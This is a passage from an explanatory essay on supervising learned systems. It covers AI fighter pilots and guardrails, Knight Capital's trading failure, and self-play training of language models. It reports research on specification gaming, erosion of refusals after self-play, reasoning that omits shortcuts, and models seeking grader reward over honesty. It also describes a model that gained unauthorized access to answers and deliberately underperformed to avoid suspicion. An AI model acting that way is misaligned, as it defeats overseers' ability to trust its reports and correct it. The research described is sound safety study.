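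This time the software included the training rules, and the program reported no violations. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes coded "safety trips" meant to prevent collisions and dangerous maneuvers, so the good record doesn't show what the learned pilots would have done without them. James Valpiani, the head of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civilian nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for systems essential to flight.

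In May 2024, the Air Force trusted an AI-controlled fighter jet enough for its secretary, Frank Kendall, to ride in it at over 550 miles an hour, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

In the fall of 2025 the X-62A flew about six more tests, in which AI pilots tried to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the crew took off by hand, chose an AI pilot on a tablet and pressed "go". They took back control when the test ended or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. Most of the maneuvers looked familiar, but once, to go left, the AI banked right and pushed the nose down, so that the crew floated out of their seats. The crew could not have predicted this from their own training, but they could see it happening and could take back control.

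Lockheed Martin, which built these AI pilots, said its engineers could debug and test changes within hours, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). In April 2026 the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. It made 27 interceptions in eight flights, according to the company's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). All the test flights carry a human safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

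A safety pilot may react too slowly, so engineers are also working on automatic limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a safe recovery maneuver at once. If the recovery would leave plenty of room, the pilot's command $u_{\text{pilot}}$ passes through unchanged. As the room shrinks, the system mixes in the recovery command $u_{\text{safe}}$:

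$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose a jet is diving toward a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet. If it would level off at 9,000 feet when pulled up, $\lambda$ stays at 0. If it would level off just above 5,000 feet, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the system takes over. The system doesn't use the pilot's reasons for diving, so it could supervise an AI whose strategy nobody understands. In five flights it kept the X-62A within its limits even when pilots tried to break them, but all the pilots were human. The system also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and on someone having thought of the right limits.

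### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The most expensive failure among these cases came from software written by hand rather than a learned strategy. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of that software.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later traced the failure to an update. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on. Because of another change years earlier, the function no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades.

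Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight also had no automatic control to stop trading when the firm's total position grew too large.

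| Case | Evidence | Who could see | Who could stop it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs | Simulation | Researchers, completely | Researchers | Researchers |
| German gas stations | Observation | Anyone saw prices, but only owners and suppliers could inspect the software | Station owners | Owners and suppliers |
| Data-center cooling | Observation, by its developers | Operators | Operators and automatic limits | Engineers, with operators setting limits |
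| AlphaDogfight | Simulation | Organizers and developers | Organizers | Developers, between rounds |
| X-62A | Observation, in test flights | Crew and engineers | Safety pilots and automatic limits | Engineers, sometimes within hours |
| Knight Capital | Observation | Staff, who missed the warnings | Staff, too late | Engineers |

Knight's engineers could read their code, but this didn't help them in time. Like the students with the faulty calculator, they had evidence of the error and didn't recognize it. The cooling system's strategy was harder to read, but it acted only every five minutes, and its limits didn't depend on anyone diagnosing a fault first. For Knight and the cooling system, speed and supervision explain the outcomes better than whether the strategy was learned.

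A handful of cases isn't enough to settle the matter, though. Knight is famous because it failed, while Google and the Air Force supervised their showcase projects unusually carefully. Knight could also delete Power Peg once it found the fault, but a learned habit such as punishing competitors is harder to remove.

Speed doesn't explain what happened at the gas stations either. Margins took about a year to rise, which left plenty of time to intervene. Faster alerts or a better off switch would not have helped drivers, because the alerts would have gone to the stations' owners.

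## Does any of this carry over to language models trained by self-play?

Researchers have borrowed AlphaGo Zero's method for language models, and some of them describe the result as learning from "zero data". In Go that was nearly true, because AlphaGo Zero's network started from random numbers. But developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of human text, then train it on reward. "Zero data" means that people supplied no examples, or no questions, during this later stage. Ineffable Intelligence plans to leave out the human text too, but all the language models researchers have studied so far start from it.

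Experiments on these models can therefore show whether it matters who sets the tasks and how much of what a model learned from people survives when developers add training on reward, but not how a system behaves if it has never learned from people.

### Reward without examples of reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) that it had further trained a pretrained model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reward alone. It trained the model on questions in mathematics, programming and logic without showing it any examples of how to reason, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

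At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked whether the final answer was correct, for instance by running test cases on the model's code, and whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. Training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely, including whatever reasoning led to them. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

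Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its steps without being taught to.

A small penalty discouraged DeepSeek's model from moving far from a reference model, much as a penalty kept self-taught drivers close to human habits. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to a fixed reference.

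The written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of the pretraining text. This didn't lower the model's reward, which didn't depend on readability. The company first trained the model's successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so on an English question, reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

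This is a fairly clear case of a system becoming harder to follow because people left out human examples. But the repair changed the examples and the reward, so we can't tell from it whether examples alone would have been enough. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also didn't learn by self-play, since it had no opponent or partner and answered questions that people had collected.

### A model that sets its own tasks

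In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also did without human-written questions. They had a single language model invent programming tasks and then solve them. To set a task, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

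As with machine-checked proof, a computer can verify the answers without anyone understanding how the model found them. The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks. If $p$ is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for having set that task is

$$r_{\text{set}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward for tasks the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 for a task the model solves four times, 0.875 for a task it solves once, and 0 for a task it never solves.

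The models were small even for May 2025, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best 7-billion-parameter version improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. The self-trained version still scored only 20% on the 2024 AIME. When training started from Meta's Llama 3.1, self-set tasks were less effective than an existing method that used human mathematics problems, raising the average to 19.2 compared with 20.5.

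The gains depended heavily on what the model had already learned from people. Among the versions that started from coding models, the one with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Training a model only to solve tasks, rather than to both set and solve them, lowered its average by just 1.4 points. Pretraining apparently gives a model enough knowledge of programming exercises to write useful ones without further training.

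While planning a new task at step 132, the Llama-based version wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", reported several other worrying passages from the same model, and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

The passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal. The instructions had asked for a puzzle to challenge a test subject, and the model received the highest reward for puzzles it usually failed to solve, so its task was more or less to outsmart the solver. The task didn't require contempt for "less intelligent humans," and a network that had never read human writing couldn't have produced that phrase.

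### Successors and their limits

Later projects have extended the method to tasks whose answers a computer can't check. In September 2025, Kuba, Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model at Meta to follow instructions that it wrote for itself (*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*). A second network, called a reward model, scored the responses. When writing instructions, the model earned more reward if the responses scored badly. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on human-written instructions won 40.9%. The original would win a third of comparisons with itself, and the rest would be ties or losses.

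*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, May 2026) extended self-play to open-ended tasks. One copy of a model reads a Wikipedia article and sets a question or writing task based on it. A second copy, which isn't shown the article, must search for the information it needs to do the task. A third copy, which never changes, writes grading criteria from the article and grades the result. The task-setter gets the highest reward when the average grade is one half, whereas Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks that are nearly always too hard. The largest improvement on open-ended tasks was from 24.4 to 34.8, slightly above the 33.4 that the same starting model reached by training on about 9,000 tasks from outside sources. With another starting model, training on the outside tasks worked slightly better.

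| System | Starting model | Source of the tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 671 billion parameters | People | Checks of answers and format |
| Absolute Zero (May 2025) | 3 to 14 billion | The model | Running code |
| Language Self-Play (September 2025) | 3 billion | The model | A reward model and the original model |
| SCOPE (May 2026) | 7 to 8 billion | The model, from Wikipedia articles | A frozen copy of the original model |

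In November 2026, Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed this work in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that most of it still concerned tasks with checkable answers. When they asked several current models to invent questions without any examples, each model produced a markedly different range. Differences in pretraining could therefore lead two models to practice quite different things under the same self-play procedure.

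Yu and colleagues also report that the gains fade. In one mathematics experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of self-training. Further rounds added little or made it worse. The researchers suspect that the model was learning from its own accumulated mistakes. In Go, the final score would have corrected such mistakes, but this model trained on answers it had labeled itself.

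### How the players gamed their own game

In some of Kuba and colleagues' runs, self-play degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when that clearly didn't help. In SCOPE, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to prefer them, and the task-setter drifted toward generic tasks unrelated to the article it had read.

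The long answers and the Python are ordinary specification gaming. They come from a judge whose preferences a model can exploit, and they can also happen when people write the questions. DeepSeek, for example, used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final round of training, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them. The generic tasks, however, do come from self-play, because a model can't shift its training toward tasks that are easy to exploit unless it sets its own tasks.

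Both teams stabilized training by using a copy of the model from before self-play. Kuba and colleagues had this original model grade every exchange from 0 to 7 and added the grade to both players' rewards, which let them continue training more or less indefinitely. Kwan and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to reject tasks that strayed from the article, and added a penalty for long answers. The original model had learned what sensible questions and helpful answers look like from human data, so that data still guided the self-play indirectly.

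This approach is limited by how well the original model can judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the right answer 36% of the time without written criteria and 75% of the time with them. Written criteria improved every model, but no model averaged above 84%.

### Whether safety training wears off

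In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how four Absolute Zero models responded to harmful requests before and after self-play. They used no tricks to get around refusals and had other models judge the responses.

| Starting model | Safe responses to 400 harmful requests | Safe responses to about 21,000 harmful requests | Refusals of 160 requests for malware |
|---|---|---|---|
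| 7 billion, general | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| 14 billion, general | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| 7 billion, coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14 billion, coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of the malware requests to refusing one. Shao and colleagues call this kind of unintended change "misevolution". The change happened even though the tasks the models had set themselves contained nothing openly harmful, possibly because the models had spent their training writing and analyzing code on request and had never been rewarded for refusing.

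The study doesn't compare these models with others that trained for as long on human-written problems, so it can't show whether self-play caused their decline in safety. Earlier research that Shao and colleagues cite found that ordinary further training can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. Shao and colleagues also gave a coding agent notes on strategies from its own past work, and its refusals of malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% without any further training.

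Kwan and colleagues trained two versions of each of three starting models, one on self-set tasks and one on outside tasks, with the same judge, and compared their performance. These pairs are nearly right for a fair test. Running Shao and colleagues' safety tests on them would show whether self-set tasks make the decline worse.

Self-play makes one safeguard harder to apply. When people choose the training examples, they can include some that teach the model to refuse, but nobody selects the tasks a model sets for itself. Developers can still add safety training afterwards. A short round of it raised the 7-billion-parameter general model from 59.5% to 62.75% on the first test, recovering almost three-quarters of the loss. Self-play can also strengthen refusals if the reward favors them, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*.

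The speed of the change also matters for control. Shao and colleagues repeated the self-play for 200 steps, tested the models every ten steps, and saw safety decline gradually. Developers who tested that often could stop and go back to an earlier version. They would have had much less warning with a simulated customer-service agent that learned from notes on past conversations. Its behavior was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed within ten, after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

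### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which gave no written explanation of its moves, a language model writes out its reasoning, so overseers can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. Developers might also be tempted to penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Such a penalty could backfire because it applies only to what the model writes. The model could avoid it by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and its written reasoning would then look better than its behavior.

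For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but based the safety reward on the reasoning as well. It had a good reason to include the reasoning, since users could read it and it might contain something harmful. But doing so still risks interfering with the reasoning.

That risk comes from reward training in general and doesn't require self-play or a lack of human examples. A system that had never learned a human language would give overseers no reasoning to read in the first place.

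### Pleasing the grader

A language model that does well on every task its developers set may be pursuing what they want, or it may be pursuing whatever it predicts will be rewarded by the grader, the program that scores its work. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In CoinRun, researchers could tell two such goals apart by moving the coin. Developers can't do the same with a grader, because every training task has one, and a model that aims for a high grade will adapt to any new task as well as a model with the intended goal.

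Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. If the copies behave differently, the model's belief about the grader is affecting what it does.

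The grader's preference could have been stated in the prompt, but models tend to recognize this as a test. One model chose the option that users preferred and explained that graders would reward it for doing so.

The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

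| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers ran a check on 14 coding tests, using harmless style choices such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, so the model had not simply become more responsive to invented documents.

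This evidence comes from a single training run without the safety training that normally follows, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The researchers also applied the method to another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. The shift toward the grader's preference averaged 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in versions that had learned to cheat on tests.

In tests aimed at this behavior, the two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of their attempts but took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42%, so someone reading the models' reasoning would have missed some of this behavior.

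Højmark and colleagues expect the habit to spread as developers train models on reward for longer, because working out what the grader will reward scores well in many kinds of task. They also expect models that know more about their own situation to discover this strategy more easily, even with the same amount of training.

None of this depends on self-play, since o3 didn't learn by playing against itself. The prediction might still apply to a system like Absolute Zero, whose tasks grow more diverse during training while the scoring method stays the same. But nobody seems to have measured whether such models become more concerned with their grader.

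### Human text as a source of misconduct

Byrnes credits the mostly decent behavior of language models to their imitation of people. The Absolute Zero models give his view some support. They responded safely to most harmful requests before self-play, and training on results alone made safe responses less common. But people also write about cheating, lying and covering things up, and a model can learn all of that from the same text.

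Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This required knowing what makes people suspicious. Kumar and Garrabrant had expected knowledge of people, which AlphaGo Zero lacks, to help a system deceive them.

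Human text may also affect how a model changes when it learns to cheat. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of misalignment arising from reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Højmark and colleagues summarize this and similar work as showing that training on open cheating made models misbehave on unrelated prompts too. Developers can partly prevent the spread by telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed. The cheat and its reward stay the same, so the difference must come from how the model interprets what it is doing, and it learned from people that cheating usually goes with other kinds of dishonesty. The CoastRunners boat agent had no such associations, so learning to exploit its score did not also teach it to lie.

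Human text therefore makes a model safer only in some respects. It gives the model decent initial habits, written reasoning that people can inspect, and some idea of what a request means. It also teaches the model what a grader is and how people hide things. The experiments on o3 relied on that kind of knowledge, because the researchers could change whether a model kept its promises just by training it on documents, which wouldn't work on AlphaGo Zero.
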